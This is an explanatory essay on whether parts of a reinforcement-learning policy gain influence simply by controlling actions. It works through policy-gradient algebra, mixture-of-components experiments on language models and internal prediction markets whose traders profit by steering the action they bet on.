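# Policy components that gain reinforcement by controlling actions during training

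## Reinforcement learning, policy components and the argument about control

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the system's policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A large policy contains more than one way of choosing an action, and these ways can conflict.

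Suppose a language model training on arithmetic word problems has formed two habits, working the sum out in prose and writing and running a short program. Only one of them produces the answer to any given problem. Out of every hundred answers, prose produces 80 and gets 60% of them right, while the program habit produces the other 20 and gets 90% right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, prose earns 48 rewards and the program habit earns 18. The program habit is more accurate but earns fewer than half as many rewards because it is seldom used. If rewards strengthen whatever produced them, prose seems likely to grow at the program habit's expense, although the policy would do better without prose. Does training behave like this? More generally, can a part of a policy gain influence by controlling actions, whether or not it serves the reward well?

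### What a training update does

The simplest algorithm for which one can ask this is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It is a policy gradient, a training method that makes sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. After the policy takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the algorithm changes the network's weights θ by

α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

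Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, α is a small step size, and b is the baseline. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The middle factor determines how far to move, and whether to move forwards or backwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens the procedure to supervised learning in which the labels are the actions the system took, weighted by how well they turned out. Unlike the labels in ordinary supervised learning, which come from an outside source, these depend on what the policy already tends to do.

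Training is on-policy when it uses only actions that the current policy chose. In the arithmetic case, four-fifths of the evidence about what works is therefore about prose. A trainer can also use answers from another policy, such as an older copy of the model, but must then correct for the mismatch. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the usual correction, which weights each answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the older copy used prose half the time and otherwise answered in the same way, each of its prose answers would count 1.6 times (0.8 over 0.5) and each of its program answers 0.4 times (0.2 over 0.5).

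The baseline makes the reward relative. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal baseline for a language model as the policy's expected reward on the prompt. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a system for training such models at scale, approximates this with the mean reward of a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. An action's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward in that situation. In the arithmetic case, the average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.34 and a wrong one has −0.66. Over many problems, the average advantage is −0.06 for prose answers and +0.24 for program answers.

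A baseline that does not depend on which action the policy took leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and affects only how widely single updates scatter around that average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against mistaking the baseline for a penalty on mediocre actions.

### Circuits, heuristics and shards

A component is a part of a policy that favours certain actions and can gain or lose influence separately from other parts. The two habits in the arithmetic case are meant as components. A component can also be a circuit, which is interpretability researchers' term for a group of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. A heuristic is a rule of behaviour described by what triggers it and what it leads to, without specifying where in the weights it sits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on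 how training selects among "cognitive patterns", borrows an example from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, in which a policy grabs trash with a particular motor routine if a trash detector is active near the centre of the visual field.

The third reading, the shard, comes from shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as influences on decisions that are formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. For example, when somebody sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, become more influential next time. Turner applied the same idea to artificial systems in *Reward is not the optimization target*. On this view, rewarding a system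 for picking up trash strengthens whatever subroutines recognised the trash, approached it and put it away, rather than giving the system reward as a goal.

Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, describes how computations that steer actions toward reward are strengthened and so gain more control over later actions. In Udell's example, a baby whose movements are still mostly random gets a lollipop onto its tongue. A crude built-in mechanism gives the computations running at that moment "more staying power", making them more likely to run again when the same cues appear. If they didn't lead to the lollipop by chance, they will lead to more lollipops and be strengthened further. The mechanism also strengthens random jitters that happened to coincide with the reward, but Udell expects these to fade, or at most leave a few tics, because they lead to punishment about as readily as to reward. On this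 view, a component can be reinforced once just for being active at the right moment, but it needs a real connection with reward to keep being reinforced. Udell argues for this from plausibility and reports no experiment.

The standing complaint against shard theory is that nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to count the shards in a network or locate one. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* gives an example. Suppose a system does something useless shortly before it does something that earns a reward. Training will probably strengthen the useless action too. But a shard is by definition a set of computations that were useful for reaching reward, so the useless action belongs to no shard, even though it was strengthened. Some of the network's computations then belong to shards and others don't, but this distinction predicts nothing about either group. The author is otherwise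 sympathetic to shard theory but could not derive from it any prediction about plain policy-gradient systems that was both falsifiable and non-obvious.

*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* suggests a way to make the term measurable: record the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's weights, then use a sparse autoencoder to find directions of change that keep recurring. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each item in a data set from a few entries in a learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry would count as a shard. The idea is sensible because it defines a shard by how training changes it. But it was only a suggestion, and its author warned that a record of weight changes is vastly larger than the data on which researchers usually train such autoencoders, and that the changes might not break up into a few recurring pieces.

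For the question about control, a component only has to be something that training can strengthen without strengthening the rest of the policy. It does not have to be a shard or even a tidy circuit. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) illustrate the idea with a taqueria in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*. One cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat, and a third wraps the burrito. When customers fall ill from the meat, only the second cook should change something, because the complaints contain no information about the tortillas or the wrapping. If every complaint changed how all three cooks worked, there would be little reason to treat them as separate components.

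### Merit, and the argument in four premises

A similar worry about control arises in theories that model an agent as a market of subagents who bet with one another, since a subagent may win its bet by steering the action it bet on. In a market, traders should gain wealth, and so influence, by being right more often than the prices imply. A component of a policy need not forecast anything. It produces actions, which are neither true nor false, so its merit is how much more or less reward those actions earn on average than the policy as a whole. The policy's average is the baseline, like the odds at which a trader breaks even, so a component that only matches the average has zero merit.

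In the arithmetic case, the merit of prose is −0.06 and that of the program is +0.24, the same as their average advantages. A component's merit depends on the other components in the policy. Call the probability that a component determines the action its share of control. When there are only two components, the merit of each is the other's share multiplied by the difference between their average rewards, which for the program habit is 0.8 × 0.3. If the program's share rose from 20% to 90%, its merit would fall to 0.03, even though its answers would be just as good as before. The toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay on when training produces systems that reason explicitly about their reward, also uses the share of attempts that follow one pattern of reasoning and the difference in average reward between those attempts and the rest.

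With these terms the argument that control pays regardless of merit runs as follows.

1. Components gain and lose influence separately.
2. An update strengthens the components behind the action taken.
3. A strengthened component controls more later actions.
4. The credit does not depend on whether another component would have earned more.

Therefore influence compounds. A component that starts with a large share of control receives more credit, which increases its share, regardless of its merit. The arithmetic case, with 48 rewards against 18, makes this conclusion persuasive. The last three premises concern the update rule and its consequences, so we can do much of the checking with algebra, but the first is a claim about what networks are like inside.

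### Do components gain influence separately?

On a strong reading of the first premise, an update to one component has no implications for any other. Chang and colleagues proved that policy gradients do not meet this standard. They describe a policy as a society of functions, one for each action. Each function computes a bid, which in a policy gradient is the action's probability, and a fixed rule selects among the bids. Training changes each function through a feedback signal. A learning algorithm passes their test if knowing one signal does not help to compress the description of another, given a full record of the episode and of the functions before the update. Certain methods that learn a value for each action, one step at a time, pass if the sequence of decisions contains no cycles. All policy-gradient methods fail. Roughly, this is because probabilities must sum to one, so raising one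 lowers the others, and because in REINFORCE a single reward at the end of an episode scales the update for every decision in it.

The coupling seems to make algorithms adapt less efficiently when a task changes. In Chang and colleagues' smallest experiment, the best strategy in the training task was to take actions A, B and C in that order, and a second task changed only the last step. They compared PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, with an algorithm of their own that passes the modularity test. Both learned the first task about equally fast, but the modular algorithm adapted to the second 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO. This result fits the theory, although the two algorithms differ in more than modularity. Chang and colleagues also caution that the theory describes the causal structure of algorithms in the abstract, and that there is a gap between that and any particular program.

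Still, the argument about control requires only that an update can shift the balance of influence between two components, which is a much weaker condition than full independence. This can happen even though probabilities sum to one. If anything, that constraint makes the two compete more directly, since any share of control that prose gains is one the program loses. A more serious obstacle would arise if the same weights served both habits, so that strengthening one always strengthened the other.

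Millidge considers that possibility in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022). The view that best supports the premise is that training builds several loosely connected circuits, each of which pushes for some behaviour that earned rewards in the past, and a final step turns their combined pushes into probabilities. The opposite view is that the network is one big circuit and each reward slightly alters everything. An intermediate view is that the separate parts are rival interpretations of the situation, and a single mechanism picks the action. The evidence Millidge found was mixed. In Inception V1, a closely studied image classifier, detectors for curves feed detectors for fur, which feed detectors for dogs, and the higher features depend on many of the lower ones. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, researchers have isolated circuits for particular jobs, such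 as continuing a repeated pattern or working out which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Transformers also add the outputs of their layers together, which may favour separable parts. None of this evidence came from networks trained with policy gradients, and Millidge knew of almost no studies of such networks at a reasonable size.

*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* cites a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning after a language model's initial training changes only a small fraction of its weights. This is what one would expect if, as many people suspect, such training mainly strengthens or weakens a few existing circuits. But the finding is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the few altered weights could be in a part of the network that several habits share.

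Measuring each component's influence before and after an update would settle the matter in a given network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sketches a way to do this by removing a component, for instance by setting its weights to zero, and measuring how far the action probabilities move. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In the arithmetic case, if removing one habit leaves every answer to the other, removing prose gives a divergence of ln(1/0.2), about 1.61, and removing the program gives ln(1/0.8), about 0.22. If training then raised one figure and lowered the other, the two habits would have gained and lost influence separately in the sense the argument requires. However, this method requires knowing what to remove. The essay offers zeroed weights only as an illustration and expresses doubt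 that such interventions correspond to anything meaningful in the network.

Another approach is to classify the network's behaviour instead of looking inside it. *Physics of RL* classes each whole attempt at a task as reward-seeking or not, then examines how the proportions change. Any two habits that an observer can tell apart in the output will have shares of control, and one share can grow while the other shrinks. However, the classes may not correspond to separate machinery in the network. The model partly allows for this by letting a gain in one training environment spill over into others, but it treats skill at reward-seeking and skill at the task as independent, which its author lists among the unrealistic assumptions.

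The premise is safe to assume in small models but uncertain in large networks. A policy that keeps one adjustable number for each habit and converts those numbers into probabilities satisfies it by construction. In such a policy, prose and program are separate units, and we can calculate whether the 48 rewards outweigh the 18.

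## How a policy gradient divides credit among components

The 48 rewards do not outweigh the 18, as a simple model shows. Each habit has one adjustable number, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into the habits' shares of control, here 0.8 and 0.2, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Under REINFORCE without a baseline, an answer from prose changes the prose logit by the reward times (1 − 0.8), and an answer from the program changes it by the reward times (0 − 0.8). These figures leave out the step size for now, since it multiplies them all equally.

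Wrong answers get no reward, so they don't change the logits. Over a hundred answers, the 48 correct prose answers each raise the prose logit by 0.2, for a total of 9.6, while the 18 correct program answers each lower it by 0.8, for a total of 14.4. The prose logit therefore falls by 4.8, and the program logit rises by 4.8. Prose answers are rewarded more often, but each reward raises the prose logit by only a quarter as much as a program reward raises the program logit. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) attributes this to the softmax, which makes the change to a chosen action's logit proportional to one minus the action's probability, so rare actions get larger updates when they occur.

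### Responsibility for an action

Prose and the program never produce the same answer, so it is always clear which of them acted. Other components may overlap. Let component i, when it is in control, take action a with probability p_i(a). If w_i is its share of control, the policy as a whole takes the action with probability

π(a) = w_1 p_1(a) + w_2 p_2(a) + …

An observer who sees only the action cannot be sure which component chose it, but Bayes' rule gives the odds. The component's responsibility for the action is

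r_i(a) = w_i p_i(a) / π(a)

This is the probability that component i was in control, given that the policy took action a.

The update follows in two steps. Raising logit i slightly raises w_i at the rate w_i(1 − w_i) and lowers every other share w_j at the rate w_i w_j. The combined effect on π(a) is w_i p_i(a) − w_i π(a), and dividing by π(a) gives the gradient of the log-probability. After action a earns reward R, logit i therefore changes by

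α · R · (r_i(a) − w_i)

A component's share is the probability, before the action is observed, that the component was in control. Its responsibility is the same probability after the action is observed. The update multiplies the reward by responsibility minus share, so a component gains influence from a rewarded action only if it gave that action a higher probability than the policy as a whole did. If all the components gave the action the same probability, the update shifts no influence between them, however large the reward.

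A designer who can record which component acted can replace the responsibility with 1 for that component and 0 for the others. Zaki, Mohan and colleagues (2022) do this in *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning*, using ready-made controllers for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. At each step, their algorithm draws one controller from a softmax, and it trains only the softmax. The average update is unchanged because the responsibility is the average of those ones and zeros.

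### Share times merit

To find the average update, weight each action's update by π(a), the probability of the action. This cancels the π(a) in the denominator of the responsibility and leaves

average credit to component i = w_i (Q_i − V)

where Q_i is the expected reward when component i is in control and V is the expected reward of the whole policy. The difference Q_i − V is the component's merit. Merit sets the sign of the credit, and share of control scales its size. For prose the formula gives 0.8 × (−0.06) = −0.048 per answer, which is the loss of 4.8 per hundred found above. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive the same formula for a language model that mixes several fixed ways of responding.

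The fourth premise of the argument for control, that credit does not depend on whether another component would have earned more, holds only for a single update, where R(r_i − w_i) has no term for the alternatives. Over many updates, the other components' rewards matter because the subtracted w_i applies to every reward, including theirs. This subtracts an average of w_i V from component i's credit, and V is higher when the others do better. A component with 99% of the control and slightly below-average rewards therefore loses influence on average. Its large share speeds up this loss, just as it would speed up its gains if its merit were positive.

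### An example with overlapping components

Component A has a share of 0.6 and goes left with probability 0.9. Component B has a share of 0.4 and goes left with probability 0.2. The reward is 0.5 for going left and 1 for going right. The policy goes left with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and its expected reward is 0.69.

| Action | Probability | A's responsibility | Reward | Change to A, no baseline | Change to A, baseline 0.69 |
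|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.62 | 0.871 | 0.5 | +0.135 | −0.051 |
| Right | 0.38 | 0.158 | 1 | −0.442 | −0.137 |

A is the worse component, earning 0.55 on average when in control, against 0.9 for B. Without a baseline, the average change to A is 0.62 × 0.135 − 0.38 × 0.442 = −0.084, which matches 0.6 × (0.55 − 0.69). But 62% of single updates strengthen A, so anyone who watched only a few would probably conclude that it was gaining because it controlled most of the actions. Adding a baseline doesn't change the average, but it makes updates from both actions weaken A.

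Suppose instead that both actions pay 1. Without a baseline, 62% of updates raise A's logit by 0.271 and 38% lower it by 0.442, so the average change is zero. In an actual run the rises and falls will not cancel exactly, so A's influence changes by chance. A baseline of 1 would prevent this, because every advantage would be zero, but it would not be enough if the rewards were random. If each action paid 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, every reward would still be 1 above or below the baseline, and chance would determine whether each update strengthened or weakened A.

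Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, separate these effects for a choice between two actions with random rewards. They use the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to account for how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. One term in their equation, which they call selection, is proportional to the difference in average reward. Another term is random, and they name it after genetic drift, the chance change of gene frequencies in a small population. When the average rewards are equal, selection is zero but the random term remains. Selection is proportional to the step size and the leading part of the random term to its square, so smaller steps shrink the random term relative to selection.

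### The cost of a small share

Although a better component gains on average, it may gain very slowly. Take two components that each always choose their own action, and let d be the difference in their average rewards. If the better one has share w, its merit is (1 − w)d. Its logit therefore rises at the rate w(1 − w)d, and the other's falls at the same rate, so the gap between them grows at 2w(1 − w)d. The softmax turns a change in this gap into a change in share at the rate w(1 − w). Multiplying the two gives

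dw/dt = 2 w² (1 − w)² d

One unit of time here is 1/α updates, or a hundred updates if the step size is 0.01. Integrating gives the time the better component needs to reach a share of one half:

T = [1/w − 1/(1 − w) + 2 ln((1 − w)/w)] / 2d

A component that starts at 10% needs about 6.6/d units to reach 50%, and one that starts at 1% needs about 54/d. In the arithmetic case, d is 0.3 and the program starts at 20%, so it reaches 50% after about 11 units, or 1,100 updates at a step size of 0.01. If it had started at 1%, it would have needed about 18,000 updates.

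The small share slows the component's growth in two ways. The component rarely acts, so its logit seldom gets a large update, and when the logit does rise, the softmax turns that into very little extra probability. In replicator dynamics, a standard model of how strategies spread through a population, the share slows growth only once: with two strategies, dw/dt = w(1 − w)d. Starting at 1% instead of 10% roughly doubles the wait under replicator dynamics, but makes it eight times as long under the policy gradient.

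*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows how the extra factor slows learning when circumstances change. In its example, a player wins by matching an opponent's coin, which shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, a policy-gradient player nearly always shows heads, so its logit for tails rises slowly. When the player was also given a third action that always forfeited the round, its shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The shortfall of Hedge, an algorithm that adds each action's payoffs to its logit, stayed constant. Both players saw every action's payoff in every round, so missing information does not explain the difference.

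Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about mistaken rewards in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. If two reward functions differ only on outputs that are sufficiently improbable at the start, the two resulting policies stay close for a given length of training, even with exact gradients. This probability threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A rare component can therefore have little effect on training for a while, whatever reward it earns.

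With more than two components, a component can have positive merit and still lose share. Suppose the best component earns 0.9 and has 5% of the control, a decent one earns 0.7 and has 70%, and a poor one earns 0.1 and has 25%. The policy's average is 0.56. The best component's logit rises at 0.05 × 0.34 = 0.017 and the decent one's at 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.098. Both have positive merit, but the decent one's logit rises almost six times as fast, so the best component's share shrinks at first. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) analyses this situation for language models that choose among reasoning patterns. In its model, the best pattern eventually wins, but the upper bound on the time this takes can grow faster than exponentially as the pattern's initial share shrinks. Whether training can stay with a worse component permanently depends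 on the randomness of sampling.

### Equal merit, unequal influence

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results about the long run, assuming exact gradients and very small steps. First, every component that earns less than the best eventually loses all its influence. Second, when two components tie for best, the ratio of the larger share to the smaller keeps growing as long as some worse component remains, because both have positive merit and the one with the larger share gains faster.

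Suppose components X and Y are equally good and have shares of 40% and 20%, and a worse component Z has the other 40%. The proof shows that the difference between 1/e^z for X and 1/e^z for Y stays constant, where z is a component's logit. The average credits add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is also constant. Together, these two constraints determine how the shares change. By the time Z has fallen to 2%, X has risen to 84% and Y has fallen to 14%, even though X and Y are equally good.

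Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the tied components end up sharing control. The constant sum of the logits implies that they do not. As Z's logit falls without limit, at least one of the others must rise without limit, and the constant difference means that only X's can, so X's share of control approaches 100%. This is the clearest case in the mixture model of a component gaining reinforcement from control regardless of merit. The policy loses no reward, since X is as good as any other component. But X and Y might behave very differently in situations that never came up in training, and then their accidental starting shares would have determined which behaviour survived.

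The starting shares can also persist because trainers of language models often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Chen and colleagues show that at the optimum each pattern's share is proportional to its starting share times exp(success rate / β). In the arithmetic case, the program starts with a 20% share. Its final share is 83% with β = 0.1 but only 40% with β = 0.3, so in the second case prose keeps most of the control despite succeeding less often. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical value of β, at which the starting shares hardly matter.

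### Actions and their missing alternatives

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, alignment researcher Abram Demski explains why learning to act is harder than learning to predict. Someone who forecasts a 60% chance of rain and then sees rain knows the forecast should have been higher, and can score any other forecast against the same outcome. An action produces only its own reward. If a policy goes left and earns 0.5, that result doesn't show that going right would have earned 1, or even whether 0.5 is good or bad. In longer tasks, it is also unclear which earlier actions led to the reward.

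Policy gradients avoid solving either problem for any single case. They credit all the actions that came before a reward, whether or not those actions helped. Demski compares this to paying a chief executive a fraction of the company's earnings without knowing whether the bonus is deserved. Many individual payments will be mistaken, but the mistakes should cancel over time, so that better actions receive more credit overall.

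In the example, the missing comparison comes from the 38% of updates in which the policy goes right. Without a baseline, single changes to A average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so it takes about 45 updates before the average is twice its standard error. With the baseline, the standard deviation is 0.04, and the first update already changes A in the correct direction. A good baseline supplies part of the missing information because it shows whether a reward is high or low for that situation.

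Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that the averaging works in a simple setting, where the same situation recurs at every step and each action always gives the same reward. Each sampled update is correct on average and has a bounded expected size. With repeated updates, the chance that the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by any given amount shrinks toward zero. They also quote a bound for exact gradients, under which the remaining shortfall after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action ever has. Reducing c from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound a hundred times larger, although the actual shortfall may be much smaller than the bound.

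The main requirement, then, is that training revisits the same situation many times. Demski believes that policy gradients need ergodicity, roughly the property that a system keeps coming back to the same states whatever happened earlier, but is unsure which assumptions are essential. Zaki and colleagues make a formal assumption of this kind for one of their algorithms, that the distribution of states settles at a guaranteed rate from any starting point. In practice, trainers create this repetition by restarting a game thousands of times or sampling a group of answers to the same prompt. If a component is useful only in a situation that arises once, it gets a single noisy update there, which may not reflect its usefulness.

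### Language models with known components

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models whose components they knew in advance. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Each question had a label, A or B. Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, while Bob did the reverse. Each reply began with the character's name, and after fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

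They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. The model ended up replying as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their label. The formula predicts this result for two components with equal shares and very different merit.

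Another of their experiments bears more directly on control. Questions were labelled by year, and the model had three components, each of which answered questions up to its own cutoff year and refused later ones. The fine-tuning examples were 80% from the 2024 component, 15% from the 2025 component and 5% from the 2026 component. On questions labelled 2025, the 2024 component refused and earned no reward, and after training on those questions the 2025 component had 81% of the control. Training on questions labelled 2026 then raised the 2026 component's share from at most 19% to 96%. In both cases, a component with about 80% of the control lost most of it because it earned no reward on the new questions.

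The first of these steps is also relevant to the result about ties. The 2025 and 2026 components can both answer questions labelled 2025, so they had roughly equal merit. Judging by the fine-tuning data, their odds started at about three to one, and they ended at more than four to one. This is consistent with a growing ratio, but the evidence is weak because it is a single comparison and the starting shares are uncertain.

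These components were artificial, and each could be identified from its first words. Chen and colleagues looked at patterns that models already used, such as how often a solution included checks of its own steps. They grouped solutions by pattern, partly using another language model, and compared how often each pattern appeared before and after reinforcement learning. Patterns with higher success rates became more common, while the success rates themselves sometimes barely changed. The grouping is open to doubt, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but the direction of the change agrees with the formula.

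*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained from scratch on mixtures of mathematical data also converge on one dominant kind of output under reinforcement learning. Models of different sizes converged on different kinds even when the data mixture was the same. The mixture model is consistent with this, because a larger model may begin with different shares of each kind or have different success rates, but it does not predict which kind will dominate.

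### What the mixture model leaves out

The mixture gives each component its own logit, whereas a network's components share many weights. Shang and colleagues show that when each output's logit depends on a list of features, the logit changes by the output's probability times its advantage, as before, plus the same product for every other output, scaled by how similar the two outputs' features are. In the arithmetic case, suppose prose and the program have features of length one and a similarity of 0.5. Half of the program's gain spills over to prose and half of prose's loss spills over to the program, so each logit moves at half its previous speed. With more components, the spillover can also raise a component's logit when its own advantage would not.

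The model also has only one situation, or treats many as one. A real policy can use prose for some problems and programs for others. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show how much this choice matters. They taught a small language model to solve two types of arithmetic problem by working either forwards from the starting value or backwards from the result. Each strategy suited one type. The fine-tuned model picked between the strategies at random and got about 80% of problems right.

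In a single-context mixture, where each strategy has one share for all problems, the two strategies would have had similar average rewards, and neither would have had much merit. Reinforcement learning instead taught the model to match strategies to problem types, and its accuracy rose above 95% even on harder problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also changed the proportions of the two types. When 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the solutions used it, whereas a single-context mixture would have moved towards using it every time. A strategy whose influence grows because more problems suit it can look like one whose influence reinforces itself, so a strategy's growing frequency is weak evidence for the argument about control.

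Zaki and colleagues analyse a policy that cannot tell states apart. It chooses among controllers using one set of logits for all states, so the credit a controller gets pools its effects across every state. In one example, there are two queues of jobs and two controllers, each of which serves one queue almost exclusively. When jobs arrive at nearly the maximum rate one server can handle, either controller alone lets one queue grow without limit, but choosing between them at random with equal probability keeps both queues stable. The value of one controller depends on how often the other acts, so the two have no fixed ranking by merit. Zaki and colleagues note that a policy with separate logits for each state would converge on the best controller in each one.

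Large networks fall between having one set of logits for all situations and having a separate set for each. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a "winner-take-all" effect in which strategies that succeed on easily solved problems spread to other problems and displace behaviour the model learned earlier. A component can then gain control in situations where it has no merit because it was reinforced in others where it does.

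Components also change during training. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning in a controlled task combined weak ingredients, such as single steps and short chains of steps, into strategies that were not present in finished form beforehand. The formula for average credit does not apply to a component that does not exist yet. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in their experiments, but found that existing ones improved with training on harder problems.

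Control also affects how quickly a component improves. If a component's own action probabilities are trainable, the same derivation shows that the average update to its parameters is its share of control times the gradient of its expected reward. A component with 80% of the control therefore gets an average update four times as large as one with 20% and the same gradient. In the arithmetic case, prose loses control to the program because its success rate is fixed at 60%. If training could raise that rate quickly enough, prose might match the program's success rate before losing its lead in control.

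## Subagents that win bets by steering the action they bet on

The argument about control is clearest in an internal prediction market, where subagents bet with one another about what will happen and the market's prices are the agent's beliefs. A subagent that bets well gains wealth, which gives it more influence over the prices. This is a sensible way to pool opinions about the weather, but it causes problems when the subagents bet on the agent's own next action and can also affect that action.

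### How wealth comes to track accuracy

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse a simple market of this kind. Every trader follows the Kelly rule, which means staking the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, given one's own beliefs. Let trader i hold a share w_i of the total wealth and give outcome x the probability p_i(x). The price at which all the bets balance is then

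p(x) = w_1 p_1(x) + w_2 p_2(x) + …

and after x happens, trader i's share becomes

w_i p_i(x) / p(x)

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Once the outcome is known, each trader's share of the wealth updates by Bayes' rule, with its earlier share in place of the prior probability that the trader is right. A trader who gave the outcome twice the market's probability doubles its wealth, and one who agreed with the market neither gains nor loses.

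In one simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues let 100 traders with fixed, randomly drawn beliefs bet repeatedly on the same event. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, traders who thought its probability was about two-thirds held most of the wealth. Since the traders' beliefs never changed, the market learned only by moving money to those whose beliefs best fitted the record.

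They also restate a well-known guarantee about log loss, which is the sum of −ln(probability given to what happened) over all rounds. The market's total loss exceeds trader i's by at most ln(1/w_i), where w_i is the trader's starting share of the wealth. This limit is 2.3 for a trader who starts with 10% and 4.6 for one who starts with 1%. Under a policy gradient, a better component waited eight times as long when it started with a 1% share instead of 10%. The market is faster because it scores every trader on every outcome, and each outcome multiplies the ratio of two traders' wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, however little wealth either has.

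The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes, so it also holds if one of the traders picks them. The prices will still become good forecasts, but a trader's wealth may no longer reflect any knowledge of the world.

### Betting on the agent's own action

An agent can bet on its own action only if it can be uncertain about what its own program will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a theory of this kind of uncertainty. A logical inductor gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the output of a given computation. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Roughly, the prices must let no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable time make unlimited profits at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm doesn't make decisions,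 but a natural next step is to try to build a decision-maker on top of it, since traders can also bet on the agent's next action.

Components A and B from the earlier example can serve as the traders. A has 60% of the wealth and assigns left a probability of 0.9, while B has 40% and assigns left a probability of 0.2. The price of left is therefore 0.62. Under the Kelly rule, A stakes 0.442 of the market's total wealth on left and B stakes 0.271 on right. If the agent goes left, A collects B's stake and its share rises to 0.871. If the agent goes right, A loses its stake and its share falls to 0.158. These shares equal A's responsibility for each action in the mixture policy.

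A's expected share depends on who picks the action. If the agent draws its action from the market's own prices, A's expected share is 0.62 × 0.871 + 0.38 × 0.158 = 0.6, the same as before. If A alone picks the action, going left 90% of the time as it predicted, its expected share is 0.9 × 0.871 + 0.1 × 0.158 = 0.80. If B alone picks, A's expected share falls to 0.30. Control is profitable for whichever trader has it, provided that the other trader holds a different belief. A has no more information about the world in the second case than in the first, and the calculation doesn't use the rewards for going left or right.

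The profits also compound. While A is in charge, the ratio of its wealth to B's roughly triples in a typical round, rising from 1.5 to 1 at the start to about 460 to 1 after five rounds.

Drawing the action from the prices removes A's advantage on average but doesn't keep the two shares stable. Every round still moves a large part of the wealth between the traders, until one has nearly all of it. Because A's expected share never changes, the probability that A ends up with nearly everything equals its starting share of 60%, regardless of merit. This is the random drift that Fabbricatore and Palyulin found in policy gradients, without any selection to oppose it.

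A poor trader can also overtake richer ones if it controls the action. Suppose a trader with 1% of the wealth can decide the action, and bets everything on an action that all the others consider only 4% likely. Each success multiplies the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's by 25, so its share of the total goes from 1% to 20%, then 86%, then 99%. *Futarchy Fix*, an essay on markets that make decisions, treats this as a general flaw of prediction markets, which pay most for events that nobody expected and so reward people for causing them. The essay proposes using reserves and loans to change the terms of each bet so that forcing an event exactly doubles the stake, whatever the event's price. That would slow the takeover, but the essay acknowledges that betting on something one can bring about would still be profitable.

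A profits from controlling the action only while the other traders fail to anticipate it. If B predicted that A would pick the action, B would also give left a probability of 0.9, and no wealth would move between them. However, when the prices also drive the action, betting on left makes left more likely. B must then either lose money or stop supporting the action it would have chosen, and A gets the action it bet on in both cases.

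### Bets that nobody settles

So far, the traders have bet only on which action the agent will take. To choose well, the agent also needs to know what each action would lead to. Futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for government by prediction market, suggests a way to find out. Traders bet on how well things will go if the government adopts a given policy, and the government adopts the policy with the best price. The market refunds the bets on the other policies because no one can check them.

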